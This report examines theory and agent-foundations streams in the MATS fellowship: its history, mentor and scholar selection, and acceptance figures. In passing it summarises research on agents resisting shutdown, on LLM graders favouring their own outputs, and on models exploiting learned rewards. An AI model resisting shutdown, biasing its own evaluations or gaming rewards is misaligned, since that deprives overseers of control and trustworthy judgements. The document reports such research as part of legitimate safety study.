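# Agent foundations and theory streams in the MATS program

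## What MATS is and what counts as a theory stream

MATS is a research fellowship for people who want to work on AI safety. It pairs each newcomer, called a scholar (recent MATS pages also use "fellow"), with an established researcher, called a mentor. Scholars receive a stipend and spend ten to twelve weeks on a research project, usually in Berkeley, California, and sometimes in London. Much of the work concerns alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend.

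Most of that work is now empirical, meaning that scholars train language models, probe them and measure how they behave. But MATS began as ML Alignment Theory Scholars, a program meant to increase the number of people doing alignment theory. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), a Stanford University group concerned with threats to human survival, launched it in late 2021.

### From a Stanford pilot to three cohorts a year

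The pilot had one mentor, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, who decided after a six-week paid trial which participants would go on to two months of research. Kidd, Warlop and Oliver Z (2022), in *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*, then announced a second round with six named mentors. They called alignment research "pre-paradigmatic", meaning the field had not settled on a framework, and wanted to back many agendas so that these would not all fail together. They still described the goal as a strong community of alignment theorists. MATS's *Summer 2022* counts the second round as the first full-scale program.

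SERI ran early cohorts with AI Safety Support, a separate organisation. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, recommended $1,538,000 for the third cohort and $1,240,840 for the fourth, both payable to AI Safety Support. MATS became a nonprofit corporation in its own right around the Summer 2024 cohort, according to MATS's *Paul "Lorxus" Rapoport*, a profile of one of that summer's scholars. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* announced the addition of an autumn cohort in 2026 and a move to three fellowships a year.

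The program's name changed twice. In the spring of 2023 the call for summer applicants, *SERI MATS*, still used "SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program". By 3 November 2023 an advertisement on a mathematics mailing list, *ML/AI Safety Research Program* (2023), used "ML Alignment & Theory Scholars", dropping SERI and adding an ampersand. The ampersand changed the subject named from alignment theory to two things scholars might study, alignment and theory.

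The later change, which removed the word "theory", happened between 30 December 2024 and May 2026. LessWrong's *MATS Program*, an encyclopedia-style entry on a forum where much alignment research appears, used the ampersand version when its editors last updated it on the earlier date. Ryan Kidd, one of the program's organisers, was among those editors, so the entry is good evidence of the name then in use. By May 2026, Alignment Forum's *SERI MATS* used "Machine Alignment, Transparency, and Security".

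MATS counts its pilot as the first cohort, so Winter 2024-25 is the seventh in *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*. The table gives totals for whole cohorts, with theory and all other streams combined. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Cohort | Dates and length | Scholars | Mentors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, Winter 2021-22 (pilot) | Six-week trial from late 2021, then a planned two months of research | – | 1 in the trial |
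| 2.0, Summer 2022 | 5 weeks online, 8 weeks in Berkeley | 31 | 7 |
| 3.0, Winter 2022-23 | 6 weeks online, 2 months in Berkeley | 58 | 17 |
| 4.0, Summer 2023 | – | 60 | 15 |
| 5.0, Winter 2023-24 | 8 January to 17 March 2024 | 63 | 20 |
| 6.0, Summer 2024 | 10 weeks | about 90 | 40 |
| 7.0, Winter 2024-25 | – | – | – |
| 8.0, Summer 2025 | 10 weeks, June to August | 98 | 57 |
| 9.0, Winter 2026 | Closing symposium on 28 March 2026 | 87 | over 50 |
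| 10.0, Summer 2026 | 12 weeks, June to August | 120 (announced) | 100 (announced) |
| 11.0, Autumn 2026 | 10 weeks, scheduled for 28 September to 4 December | – | – |

The Winter 2022-23 figures come from MATS's *Winter 2023*, the Summer 2023 figures from *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem*, and the Summer 2025 figures from MATS's *Summer 2025*. MATS published the Winter 2026 totals with its symposium.

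Between Summer 2022 and Summer 2026, the number of scholars roughly quadrupled, while the number of mentors rose fourteenfold. The number of mentors probably grew faster partly because some mentors now pool their scholars. For Summer 2026, MATS described a "megastream" whose mentors, from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organisations, shared one application and often supervised projects jointly. A mentor who co-supervises one project there counts the same in the mentor total as one who supervises three scholars alone, so theory's share of mentors could be quite different from its share of scholars.

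### How a cohort runs

MATS divides its research into tracks, which are broad research areas, and streams. A stream is one or a few mentors and their scholars, with a shared research agenda. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* lists seven current tracks: Empirical, Theory, Strategy & Forecasting, Policy & Governance, Systems Security, Biosecurity, and Founder & Field-Building.

Applicants first apply to tracks. Those who get through can then choose any number of streams within those tracks. Depending on the stream, they may have to do interviews, work tests or coding assessments, or submit writing samples, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026*. Finally, the streams and applicants rank each other, and MATS uses both sets of rankings to send each successful applicant a single offer. Until Summer 2026, each stream reviewed its own applications, according to MATS's analysis of its selection process.

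Some earlier cohorts opened with a training phase. For Summer 2022, Kidd and colleagues planned four weeks of reading and discussion at about ten hours a week, then a two-week "research sprint" to test the fit between scholar and mentor, and then eight weeks in Berkeley. The following winter's cohort also began online. The current schedule has no such phase. Scholars in the Winter 2027 cohort are to start full-time research on 19 January and finish on 10 April.

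During the research phase, a scholar meets their mentor for at least an hour a week and exchanges messages in between. Most scholars also meet weekly with a research manager, a MATS staff member who helps with planning and obstacles. MATS introduced research managers in Winter 2023-24 to replace a coaching team that had been less active in contacting scholars. Scholars usually submit a written research plan midway and present their results at a symposium in the last weeks. For Winter 2027, the stipend is $1,600 a week, or $19,200 for the twelve weeks, and MATS also covers housing and travel.

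The extension follows about two weeks later. Scholars need a strong project and their mentor's endorsement to get one, and about 80% of applicants in recent cohorts were accepted. Extensions have become longer. The one after Winter 2023-24 ran from 1 April to 25 July 2024, according to *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*, whereas MATS now funds six or twelve months. The extra time matters more for theoretical work than for other research. MATS warns on its Theory track page that theoretical work tends to take longer than empirical work and that many scholars will still be refining their results after the program.

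### Agent foundations and empirical research

Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents are, how they reason and when people can trust them. An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a chess program or an AI system that nobody has built yet. MATS describes its Theory track as a bet that bigger and better experiments will not settle some of the hardest alignment questions, and that the field will need mathematical and philosophical groundwork once AI systems are much more capable.

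Two papers by scholars in the Winter 2023-24 cohort show the difference in practice. In *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna started from the theoretical question of whether an agent that is safe in one setting is also safe in a similar one. The answer matters because developers test a system in one environment and release it into another. The paper makes the question precise in three steps.

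- They modelled the setting as a Markov decision process. This is a list of possible states, the actions open to the agent in each, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and a reward. The agent is a policy, a rule for choosing an action in every state.
- They took one kind of unsafe behaviour, resisting shutdown, and looked at whether the agent reaches a shutdown state and how long it takes.
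- They defined a distance between decision processes, so that "similar" became a number, and asked what happens to shutdown when that number is small.

They proved that safety carries over in two cases. When the policy is close to optimal, a small enough change to the environment does not make the agent take longer to shut down. When the policy meets certain constraints, which they argue hold for various models including language models, there is a limit on how fast the probability of not shutting down can rise as the environment changes. They also found natural cases where an arbitrarily small change can produce a policy that never shuts down.

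The empirical question, whether language models recognise their own writing, came from Panickssery, Bowman and Feng in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. Developers often use one language model to grade the output of others, and these graders tend to give their own text higher marks than human readers think it deserves. The researchers tested GPT-4 and Llama 2 and found that both could tell their own output from that of other models and people more often than chance. They then fine-tuned models, training them further on a narrow task, to change how well they recognised their own text, and found that the better a model did so, the more it favoured that text.

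The shutdown theorems apply to any agent that meets their assumptions, including future ones, but establish nothing about other agents. The self-recognition result covers only the models and tests used, so someone has to repeat the work to learn whether it holds for later models. A theory scholar therefore spends much of the time working out whether the definitions capture what people are worried about, a problem that projects like the self-recognition study mostly avoid. MATS tells applicants to the Theory track that finding the right formalization is part of the work.

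### Three labels and two counts

MATS's own headings have changed and do not cover the same research, so they are not a simple way to count theory streams.

In 2021 the organisers used "alignment theory" to mean the method of reasoning about alignment from first principles, without running experiments. This covered much more than agent foundations. One of their examples was a conceptual paper about machine learning, *Risks from Learned Optimization*, by Hubinger and colleagues. *Risks from Learned Optimization* discusses how a trained model might come to pursue a goal different from the one its developers trained it on.

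In 2024-25 the nearest heading was a track called "agency", which was defined by subject. It covered agent foundations, cooperative AI (how AI systems and people can avoid conflict and reach outcomes that suit them all), value learning (how a machine could work out what people want) and shard theory (the hypothesis that training gives an agent many separate drives, each active in some situations, rather than one overall goal). Some research on agency is entirely experimental and would not count as theory. In Winter 2022-23, for example, MATS scholars working with Alex Turner, a leading proponent of shard theory, studied the inner workings of a neural network that solves mazes. They found that it pursued several goals depending on context, and that they could partly steer it by altering eleven of its internal channels.

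The 2026 heading, Theory, again groups streams by method, which MATS sums up as "largely paper, pen, and proof". The track includes agent foundations, formal models of trust, the theory of interpretability (the study of what goes on inside neural networks), and AI welfare (the study of whether an AI system could have interests that matter morally). Its streams are a mixed group. Abram Demski's stream is agent foundations by its own description and concerns when people can justifiably trust an AI system. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, wants mathematicians to help explain neural networks systematically. Another stream studies what makes something a moral patient, a being whose interests count. Lee Sharkey's stream develops methods for reverse-engineering neural networks, and a stream from the organisation FLF is looking for, among others, people who can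 build software to improve collective reasoning.

Because the headings change, this report uses two counts. The narrow count includes only mentors who work on formal theories of agents, abstraction or learning agents. The broad count includes every mentor whose stream is mainly conceptual or mathematical, whatever the subject, so it also covers everyone in the narrow count. Demski belongs in both, while ARC's mentors and the mentor who works on moral status belong only in the broad count. It is doubtful whether Sharkey's and FLF's streams belong even in the broad count, although MATS lists them under Theory.

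The narrow count depends on the question a mentor works on, so a scholar who writes code can still be doing agent foundations. In Summer 2024 Paul Rapoport, a mathematician, worked under Tsvi Benson-Tilsen on natural latents, a formal account of the concepts that different minds might share, and used both category theory and computational tests. The broad count is harder to decide at its edge. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso studied the common practice of training a language model on a learned reward while penalising it for drifting too far from the original model. They proved that if extreme errors in the reward are common enough, the penalty may fail, and the model can get unlimited reward while being no more useful than before. They then measured real reward models and found milder errors. A mentor whose scholars all wrote papers like this one could be included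 in the broad count or left out, but would not be in the narrow one.

Whether theory has declined at MATS can depend on which count is used. If mentors in interpretability theory or AI welfare replace agent-foundations mentors, the narrow count falls while the broad count stays the same.

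## How MATS chose its mentors

A theory stream exists only if MATS accepts someone to lead it, so the choice of mentors largely determines how much theory a cohort contains. MATS's executives chose the mentors for Winter 2023-24 themselves. A year later, they asked 12 advisors to rate the applicants, and published the procedure with enough figures to compare the results across fields.

### Before the advisory board

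While raising money after the Summer 2023 cohort, MATS told donors that it chose mentors with a record of high-quality research or strong endorsements from alignment researchers. The Winter 2023-24 method is better documented. Prospective mentors submitted an expression of interest, which the executives reviewed. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, list what the executives mainly considered:

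- how much they expected the person's research agenda to reduce catastrophic risk from AI;
- what experts they trusted thought of the person and the agenda;
- how much the field might learn from exploring the agenda, including whether it could bring about a paradigm shift if the field needed one;
- the person's experience of research and mentoring;
- what the person would do without support from MATS;
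- how supporting the person would affect ideas and talent across the field.

The question about a paradigm shift allowed MATS to select speculative theory even when nobody could estimate its benefit. The executives also worried that backing too much of one kind of research would steer the whole field towards it, and this concern could help theory too. MATS had about 60 scholars at a time when it estimated that the field had about 500 technical researchers.

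The executives then divided the scholar places by asking how much one more scholar would add to each stream. An experienced mentor might get four scholars before a less experienced one got any, but a new mentor's first scholar might add more than an experienced mentor's eighth.

Under this method, a few people had to judge agendas from every part of the field. Rocket and colleagues therefore announced an advisory board of senior figures, which they hoped would improve the decisions and make MATS accountable to more people. Ryan Kidd gave a further reason on MATS's fundraising page, where he told donors that a team of expert advisors would select the Winter 2024-25 mentors because 78 people had applied.

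### The procedure for Winter 2024-25

According to MATS, 87 prospective mentors eventually applied. Together, they expected to take about 223 scholars, while MATS planned to accept 80 scholars. MATS selected mentors in six steps.

1. Applicants described their field, their experience of research and mentoring, the projects they might supervise and the number of scholars they wanted.
2. MATS drew up a list of about 100 possible advisors, invited about 30 and took the 12 who were available. They came from research nonprofits, the safety teams of large AI developers, policy think-tanks and grantmakers.
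3. The advisors rated applicants from 1 to 10, concentrating on those in their own fields. They could also recommend a minimum and an ideal number of scholars, say how confident they were, declare a conflict of interest and add notes. The median applicant had four reviews, and all but one had at least three.
4. MATS looked mainly at the average ratings, allowing for confidence and conflicts of interest. As a rule of thumb it accepted everyone at 7 or above. It also took some applicants between 5 and 7 to make the research more diverse.
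5. MATS allotted scholar places using the advisors' ratings and recommendations. For returning mentors it also used ratings from scholars and from its own research managers.
6. Some mentors took fewer scholars than MATS had offered them, so it gave places to other mentors and accepted more mentors from a waiting list. It also accepted one late applicant who was very prominent in the field. The cohort ended up with 77 scholars.

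MATS set the cut-offs partly to fill 80 places, so a rating of 6.5 could be enough in a large cohort but too low in a small one.

MATS calls its selection process a "chain of trust". Advisors select mentors, mentors select scholars, and scholars often select their own projects, while MATS oversees every stage. This lets staff run a program that covers many fields without being experts in all of them. However, mistakes near the top are hard to correct lower down, because a theorist whom the advisors underrate never gets to choose scholars.

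### Acceptance rates by track

MATS published the number of applicants, accepted mentors and scholars in each track. The acceptance rates and scholars per mentor in this table can be calculated from those counts. The Agency track included agent foundations.

| Track | Applicants | Accepted mentors | Acceptance rate | Scholars | Scholars per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 | 2.2 |
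| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 | 2.1 |
| Agency | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 | 1.7 |
| Governance | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 | 1.3 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 | 2.6 |
| Total | 86 | 38 | 44% | 77 | 2.0 |

The applicant counts add up to 86, one fewer than the 87 MATS reported, and MATS does not explain the difference. If the missing applicant were added to the agency track, its acceptance rate would change by less than four percentage points.

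MATS accepted 40% of agency applicants and 45% of applicants in the other four tracks. One more acceptance would have raised the agency rate to 47%, so the gap is very weak evidence that the selection process worked against the track.

The differences between the other technical tracks are larger, and they fit a policy that MATS had already announced. Mechanistic interpretability, or reverse-engineering neural networks, had featured in 37% of scholars' talks in Winter 2023-24, which Rocket and colleagues thought was too much. For the next program they planned to reduce its share and expand three other areas: evaluations, which test what AI systems can do and how they behave; scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot easily check; and control, the study of how to prevent harm even from a system that is working against its developers. If MATS kept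 to that policy the following winter, the low interpretability rate partly reflected the mix of research it wanted, as well as its judgement of the applicants.

None of these figures is an acceptance rate for theory, because the agency track mixed theory with experimental work, and someone working on the mathematics of interpretability may well have applied under interpretability. The agency track's 40% rate also doesn't show how many of its six accepted mentors worked on agent foundations rather than on other topics such as cooperative AI. MATS sorted its accepted mentors into empirical and theoretical, a division it called somewhat subjective, but did not publish the same division for applicants.

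MATS has not published ratings by track, and the acceptance rate alone doesn't show how the six agency mentors were selected. If most of them scored 7 or more, the advisors rated them highly. If most scored between 5 and 7, the advisors preferred applicants in other fields and MATS compensated by selecting for diversity.

The acceptance rates also don't cover people who never applied. MATS recruited actively in some fields. Before the Summer 2024 and Winter 2024-25 programs, it approached 25 researchers in governance, policy and national security, and received seven further expressions of interest, according to a MATS organiser's comment under the retrospective by Rocket and colleagues. If MATS was less likely to approach theorists, or theorists were more likely to expect a rejection, there could be few theory mentors even if theorists who applied were accepted at an ordinary rate.

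The gap was a little wider for scholar places than for mentors. Agency had 16% of the mentors but 13% of the scholars, since its mentors averaged 1.7 scholars each. Advisors may have recommended small agency streams, or the mentors may have wanted them. It is hard to tell which, because MATS published only the total number of scholars that mentor applicants asked for.

### The advisors' expertise

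Only one of the 12 advisors listed agent foundations as a field. Two listed cooperative AI and two listed value alignment, but these entries came from three people because advisors could list several fields. Six advisors worked on control or red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), six on interpretability, five on evaluations or demonstrations of alignment problems, and five on governance or security.

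Therefore, if an agent-foundations applicant had three reviews, at least two came from people who did not list the field. This probably matters more for theory than for experimental work. A reviewer from another field can look at an experimenter's past results and ask whether the next experiment is feasible. To assess a theory agenda, the reviewer has to judge whether the definitions capture the problem and whether anyone is likely to prove the theorems, often before there are many results to assess.

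If the specialist rates a theorist 9 and three other advisors each give a 6, the average is 6.75. That is below the level for near-automatic acceptance, even though the advisor who knows the subject best was enthusiastic.

MATS had some protection against this. Advisors could say they were unsure of a rating. MATS took applicants from the 5-to-7 range partly to counter biases it believed might remain in its sample of advisors. When it chose mentors for certain neglected research areas, it also paid special attention to the ratings of advisors who specialised in them. In the example, MATS could have given the 9 the most weight and accepted the theorist.

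MATS did not say which areas it considered neglected or how much extra attention it gave the specialists' ratings, so it is unclear whether the rule helped anyone in agent foundations. With only one specialist, the rule also makes the field depend on one person's taste. Theorists disagree about which agendas are promising, and if that advisor disliked an applicant's approach or had a conflict of interest, no second specialist could offer another view.

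Still, interpretability had six advisors and the lowest acceptance rate of any track, so having more advisors in a field did not guarantee a higher rate. Advisors who know a field well may judge it more strictly, and MATS had its own views about how many mentors each field should have. The shortage of agent-foundations advisors is better evidence that the ratings of theorists were unreliable than that they were too low.

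For Summer 2025, MATS added at least five advisors: Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Ben Garfinkel, Caspar Oesterheld, Jesse Clifton and Nate Thomas. Clifton and Oesterheld, who were MATS mentors in Winter 2023-24, study cooperation mechanisms, so the panel gained expertise in at least the cooperative AI part of the agency track. MATS did not say how many members of the enlarged panel knew agent foundations.

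### The dispute over naming the advisors

MATS hoped that publishing the procedure would let funders and collaborators trust it. At first it described the advisors only in aggregate, by field and type of employer. A commenter on the post objected that these statistics were hardly informative, because knowing that an advisor has worked at a large AI developer, or is interested in control, does not tell an outsider whether that advisor has good judgement. The commenter wanted names, which would also make particular people accountable.

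MATS replied that it had promised not to identify advisors without their consent. It compared the arrangement to anonymous peer review at a journal, where reviewers can be candid without fear of reprisal and the integrity of the process depends on the editors. It saw the MATS team and its primary funders as the editors. But it accepted that a list of names without ratings might be enough for public trust, and said it would explore this with the advisors.

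The commenter replied that the published statistics still gave too little evidence for anyone to audit the chain independently, and suggested letting advisors choose whether to be named. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, had done this. Only a minority of its recommenders went public, but the commenter thought even those names helped. The commenter also disputed the analogy, arguing that anonymous peer review is a recent invention without a great record.

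MATS later named 10 of the 12 advisors: Michael Aird, Lawrence Chan, Adam Gleave, Lewis Hammond, Marius Hobbhahn, Alex Lawsen, Neel Nanda, Ethan Perez, Lee Sharkey and Buck Shlegeris. The other two had asked not to be named. All 10 also advised on the Summer 2025 cohort.

The names make it easier to check for conflicts of interest. For example, MATS's website at the time showed that Perez, Shlegeris and Nanda were also mentors in the Winter 2024-25 cohort. MATS required advisors to flag conflicts and disregarded any ratings they gave themselves. It did not say whether competing with another applicant for the same scholar places counted as a conflict. MATS lists a conflict-of-interest policy on its *Financial Transparency* page.

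But the commenter's main point still holds, since nobody can reconstruct a decision without the ratings. The list also does not match names to fields, so an outsider cannot be sure who the agent-foundations advisor was, or whether that person is one of the two who stayed anonymous. There is a reasonable case for leaving this vague, because with only one specialist on the panel, a rejected theorist who knew the specialist's name could easily guess who gave a low rating, and the specialist might be less frank as a result. Appointing several advisors in the field would ease this problem and make the ratings more reliable.

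### Changes in 2025 and 2026

MATS expected to choose mentors for Summer 2025 in much the same way as it had for the previous winter. Applications rose from 87 to 115, and the cohort had 57 mentors, according to MATS. If all 57 came from the 115 applications, MATS accepted about half of the applicants, a slightly higher proportion than in the winter.

Research groups became more prominent in 2026. For Summer 2026, MATS planned to connect scholars either with individual mentors or with the research groups of organisations such as Anthropic, Redwood Research and ARC. According to MATS, ARC's Autumn 2026 stream pairs each scholar with the ARC mentor who suits them best. Accepting a stream like this can bring in several theory mentors at once, which may favour theorists in organisations over those who work alone. The autumn program also added tracks for biosecurity and for people founding organisations,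 so theorists may now compete for places with applicants from more fields.

It is less clear who makes the decisions now. MATS's mentors page describes mentors' fields but not how MATS selects them. MATS is taking mentor applications for the Winter and Summer 2027 cohorts, but theorists who apply have no published confirmation that MATS still uses the cut-offs of 5 and 7 or gives specialists special attention.

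MATS also partly moved to central review of scholars' applications starting with Winter 2026, according to *MATS fellow selection* (2026), so a selected theory mentor no longer has sole control over which applicants to consider.

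## How scholars were selected and matched to theory mentors

In the 2021 pilot, Evan Hubinger judged every participant's work and decided who would continue. From 2022, each mentor set questions for applicants and chose scholars based on their answers. For Summer 2026, MATS used a language model to score most applicants before mentors considered them. These changes helped the program handle many more applicants but gave theorists less say in the early rounds, when most applicants drop out.

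### The 2021 trial

The pilot's organisers asked discussion leaders on AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory AI safety course, to recommend promising participants, and then held interviews. Successful candidates began a paid six-week trial at ten hours a week. Ryan Kidd, who took part, recalled on the podcast Into AI Safety that it was a fairly informal online reading group.

Participants worked through Hubinger's reading list. Each then chose an existing piece of alignment research from his selection, usually a forum post, and wrote a distillation, which had to explain the work more clearly and also extend it. The organisers planned to publish 10 to 15 of these posts over ten days in December. Readers could vote and comment, and researchers Hubinger knew could offer to mentor an author they liked. But Hubinger made the final decision, and those who continued were to work on problems from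 his list.

Writing a distillation is a good test for a theorist in some ways. It is hard to explain an argument clearly without understanding it, and the extension shows whether the writer has anything to add. Each participant also had about 60 hours, far longer than an interview. But they started from someone else's argument, so the trial revealed little about whether they could choose a problem or find the right definitions themselves. The result also depended on one researcher's taste, after a first round that favoured people whom the course's discussion leaders had noticed.

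### Questions from each mentor

The next round, in Summer 2022, took open applications. Kidd and colleagues asked each mentor to write questions that would be enough to identify people they would be happy to supervise. Applicants could apply to several mentors but had to answer each one's questions. The organisers thought mentors' time was the program's main constraint, so they preferred rejecting a strong applicant to admitting a weak one.

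The following winter's mentors included the theorists John Wentworth, Vanessa Kosoy and Nate Soares. According to *SERI MATS Program*, the call for that cohort, the organisers assessed applications to each stream independently, so rejection by one mentor did not hurt an applicant's chances with others. They warned that some questions were hard and that one strong application might be worth more than several moderate ones. Applicants could also propose their own research without a mentor, although the organisers expected to be more selective with them.

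Soares ran his stream with Vivek Hebbar. Soares was at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that did much of the early work on agent foundations. *Consider trying Vivek Hebbar's alignment exercises* contains their application questions in full. There were four problems:

- Choose a proposal for aligning AI and a specific task for the system, such as guarding a diamond in a vault, and describe the training process in concrete detail. Then take two or three arguments from a list by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster. Work out whether each argument holds against the proposal, and for one of them suggest a way round it.
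- Suppose you have a computer with unlimited speed and memory, and replace human values with the goal of maximising the amount of diamond in the universe. Describe how to build an AI that would achieve this.
- Summarise a long piece of alignment research, using at most 100 words for the main idea and at most 100 for what has to be true of the world for it to work, and then give the key points.
- Choose one point from Yudkowsky's list, or from two published responses to it, and analyse it.

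Applicants had to attempt the main parts of the first problem or all of the second. Soares and Hebbar advised them to focus on one or two of the hard questions. They regarded the problems as research questions, and MIRI planned to give prizes of around $5,000 for excellent answers. The summary problem was meant mainly to find people who were good at explaining technical work.

The diamond problem removes two common explanations for why alignment is difficult: that computers are too slow to run the ideal solution, and that nobody can say exactly what people value. The applicant then has to find out what is still difficult. For example, the AI needs to recognise diamond in whatever description of the physical world it uses, and it has to pursue real diamond rather than sensor readings that indicate diamond. Soares and Hebbar discouraged polishing and wanted detailed pseudocode, a description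 of any physical equipment, every difficulty the applicant had noticed and the ideas that had failed.

One applicant later published an expanded answer. The plan was to simulate the future of the universe under every possible AI design, count the diamond each design produced, and build the best one. Most of the answer dealt with obstacles:

- Physicists don't have a complete theory of physics or a complete description of the universe, so the simulation needs approximations.
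- The simulated universe contains the computer that is running the simulation. The applicant proposed sealing the computer in a box that would exchange as little information as possible with the outside, and leaving the inside of the box out of the simulation.
- An intelligent agent inside a simulation might exploit any gap between real diamond and the program's measure of it.

The applicant gave the plan at most a 15% chance of working. Under the instructions, an answer would not be rejected for such a low estimate, because Soares and Hebbar mainly wanted to see how concretely people could think. An answer like this also shows a mentor whether someone can find the flaws in their own idea, which a degree or publication list may not show.

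One applicant answered the summary problem by summarising PreDCA, an alignment proposal by another mentor, Vanessa Kosoy. The applicant then published *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* as an addendum, and Kosoy responded in the comments.

Kosoy tested mathematics more directly. Applicants to her Winter 2023-24 stream, described in MATS's *Agent Foundations*, had to answer a set of math problems. She wanted people who had proved difficult original theorems, could turn a vague idea into a rigorous one, and could fill gaps in their knowledge from the research literature. They also needed a background in the theory of computation, probability theory, general topology (the abstract study of continuity) and functional analysis (the study of spaces of functions).

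After applications closed, one reader asked what the problems were meant to test. The reader could see how to prove two of them tediously, without gaining wider insight, but had no method for a third. A mentor can learn from the kind of proof an applicant gives. An applicant who finds the general reason a statement is true is probably better prepared for research where nobody has stated the theorem yet than one who only proves the statement.

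Kosoy joined that cohort at the last moment, too late to be included in the original announcement, *Apply for MATS Winter 2023-24*, so anyone who read only the announcement would have missed her stream. She could easily have lost applicants as a result, since few people have the background she wanted.

In *MATS Models*, Wentworth described the teams he formed in Summer 2022, each with a theorist, an experimentalist and a "distillitator", who helps the theorist put ideas into words and writes up the team's work. He thought experimentalists were the easiest to recruit, because machine learning experience on a CV is a fairly good sign. Good distillitators can show examples of their writing. He found theoretical skill the hardest to recognise, especially because most aspiring theorists are not very good at explaining things.

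If Wentworth is right, written applications are biased against some good theorists. Hubinger's distillations and most of the Soares and Hebbar problems rewarded clear prose. Mathematical problems reduce the bias, although Kosoy also wanted crisp academic writing. Wentworth could also avoid it by accepting a theorist who explained things badly and adding someone to the team to help. A mentor whose scholars work alone has less reason to accept such a theorist.

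Answering separate questions for each mentor also took applicants a lot of time. One Summer 2024 applicant recorded 31 hours, including answering questions for 13 mentors and attending interviews with 12. That was an unusually large number of interviews, and only three were with mentors whose questions the applicant had answered. But even someone applying only to theorists could have to complete several hard, unrelated problem sets.

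### The risk of a conditional place

In Summer 2022, scholars whose written answers a mentor had approved still had to do well in the two-week research sprint to secure a place for the whole summer. The sprint ended on 15 July, ten days before the Berkeley phase began.

A commenter called electroswing objected that this would deter risk-averse people. An undergraduate who failed the sprint would find out in mid-July, too late to arrange much else. The commenter compared the program to a PhD that admits a student to one laboratory and can leave them without a place if they don't fit in. Some PhD programs instead admit a group of students and let them rotate between laboratories. MATS could do the same with two or three shorter sprints, so that a scholar would lose their place only if every mentor turned them down, or it could guarantee unmatched scholars other paid work, such as writing distillations.

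The commenter accepted that the existing plan might be fine for students if more than 90% of them continued, if few would suit more than one project, and if a two-week sprint was much more informative than a one-week sprint. The last two conditions are more plausible for theory than for most research. Someone who fits Kosoy's stream because they know functional analysis may have no particular advantage in Wentworth's, and a week is very little time to judge theoretical work. Rotations might therefore have helped theorists less than experimentalists.

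But the objection was serious for this program, because Kidd and colleagues had named low risk tolerance as one of the ordinary barriers they wanted to remove. The $6,000 grant for completing the training and the sprint covered some of the financial risk but did nothing about the lost summer.

The worry came up again before Summer 2023, after the organisers announced that scholars would move from training to research "by default". A prospective applicant asked how reliable this was, having heard that many earlier participants had not been allowed to continue and had found out only near the end of training. Another commenter replied that mentors made the decision, and that only Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability, and Wentworth planned to reduce their number of scholars. A further reply corrected the point about Wentworth, whose scholars had only needed outside funding for the four-month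 extension after the program.

MATS has since dropped the training phase. That removed this risk, but mentors also lost the chance to work with a scholar before committing to them. Theory mentors now have to judge applicants from application materials, tests and interviews, so the quality of those tests matters more.

### Central review in Summer 2026

For Winter 2026, people still applied to each stream separately. MATS's *Neel Nanda stream applications due August 29* describes a common pre-application, followed by an application for each stream and any further tests the streams required. For Summer 2026, MATS added a common review before the streams evaluated applicants.

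Applicants first described their background and motivation and chose one or more tracks. MATS used a language model to remove those who clearly fell below a minimum standard. It then used a language model to score the rest against lists of criteria. Those who scored well enough could apply to individual streams, and each stream reviewed its applicants and ranked the ones it wanted. The highest-ranked received offers, and the others went on a waiting list.

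The numbers come from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, part of an unsigned analysis on a website separate from MATS's own. By its own account, the analysis uses MATS application data. Each percentage below can be calculated from its counts and is a share of the people who reached the previous stage.

| Stage | Chose Theory | Rate | Chose Empirical | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
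| Applied | 687 | – | 1,683 | – |
| Passed stage 1, the minimum standard | 600 | 87% | 1,592 | 95% |
| Reached stage 3, review by streams | 229 | 38% | 638 | 40% |
| Made at least one stream's ranking | 75 | 33% | 147 | 23% |
| Received an offer | 36 | 48% | 107 | 73% |

People who chose Theory did better than people who chose Empirical at only one stage, getting onto a stream's ranking. Once ranked, they were much less likely to receive an offer. Overall, 5.2% of them received an offer, compared with 6.4% of those who chose Empirical.

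This contradicts the analysis's summary, which reports higher pass rates for Theory and Compute Infrastructure (a smaller track) than for Empirical at most stages. Compute Infrastructure had lower rates than Empirical at every stage. The summary also lists Policy & Strategy, with 445 applicants, as the second-largest track, although Theory had 687. The counts are therefore safer to use than the summary.

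The stage 3 counts are also inconsistent. MATS's funnel has 638 Empirical applicants at that stage, while MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, from the same analysis, has 791. With the larger number, only 19% of Empirical applicants at stage 3 made a ranking. If the Theory count were too low by the same proportion, its rate would fall to about 26%, which is still higher. It is safer to leave stage 3 out and compare applicants who passed stage 1, of whom 12.5% of those who chose Theory and 9.2% of those who chose Empirical made a ranking.

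Theory applicants did worst at the last stage, when everyone on a ranking received either an offer or a place on the waiting list. People who chose Theory made up 31% of applicants but 62% of the waiting list (39 of 63). One explanation is that theory mentors were willing to accept more people than they had places for. If so, more mentors or larger streams would have produced more theory scholars from the same applicants.

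Applicants could choose several tracks, so the 36 offers were not necessarily for theory streams. Of the 126 people who received offers, 107 had chosen Empirical and 19 had not. At least 17 of the 36 must therefore have chosen both Theory and Empirical, and some of these probably went to empirical streams. The number of the 36 who had chosen Theory but not Empirical was probably well below 19, because the 19 also included any successful applicants who had chosen only governance or policy.

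People who chose Theory were also more likely to fail the first screen (13% against 5%). Theory may attract more applicants without relevant training, or the language model may have been worse at recognising unusual but suitable backgrounds. These explanations call for opposite responses, and a theorist could distinguish them by reading a sample of the 87 rejected applications.

### How a mathematician fares under the empirical score

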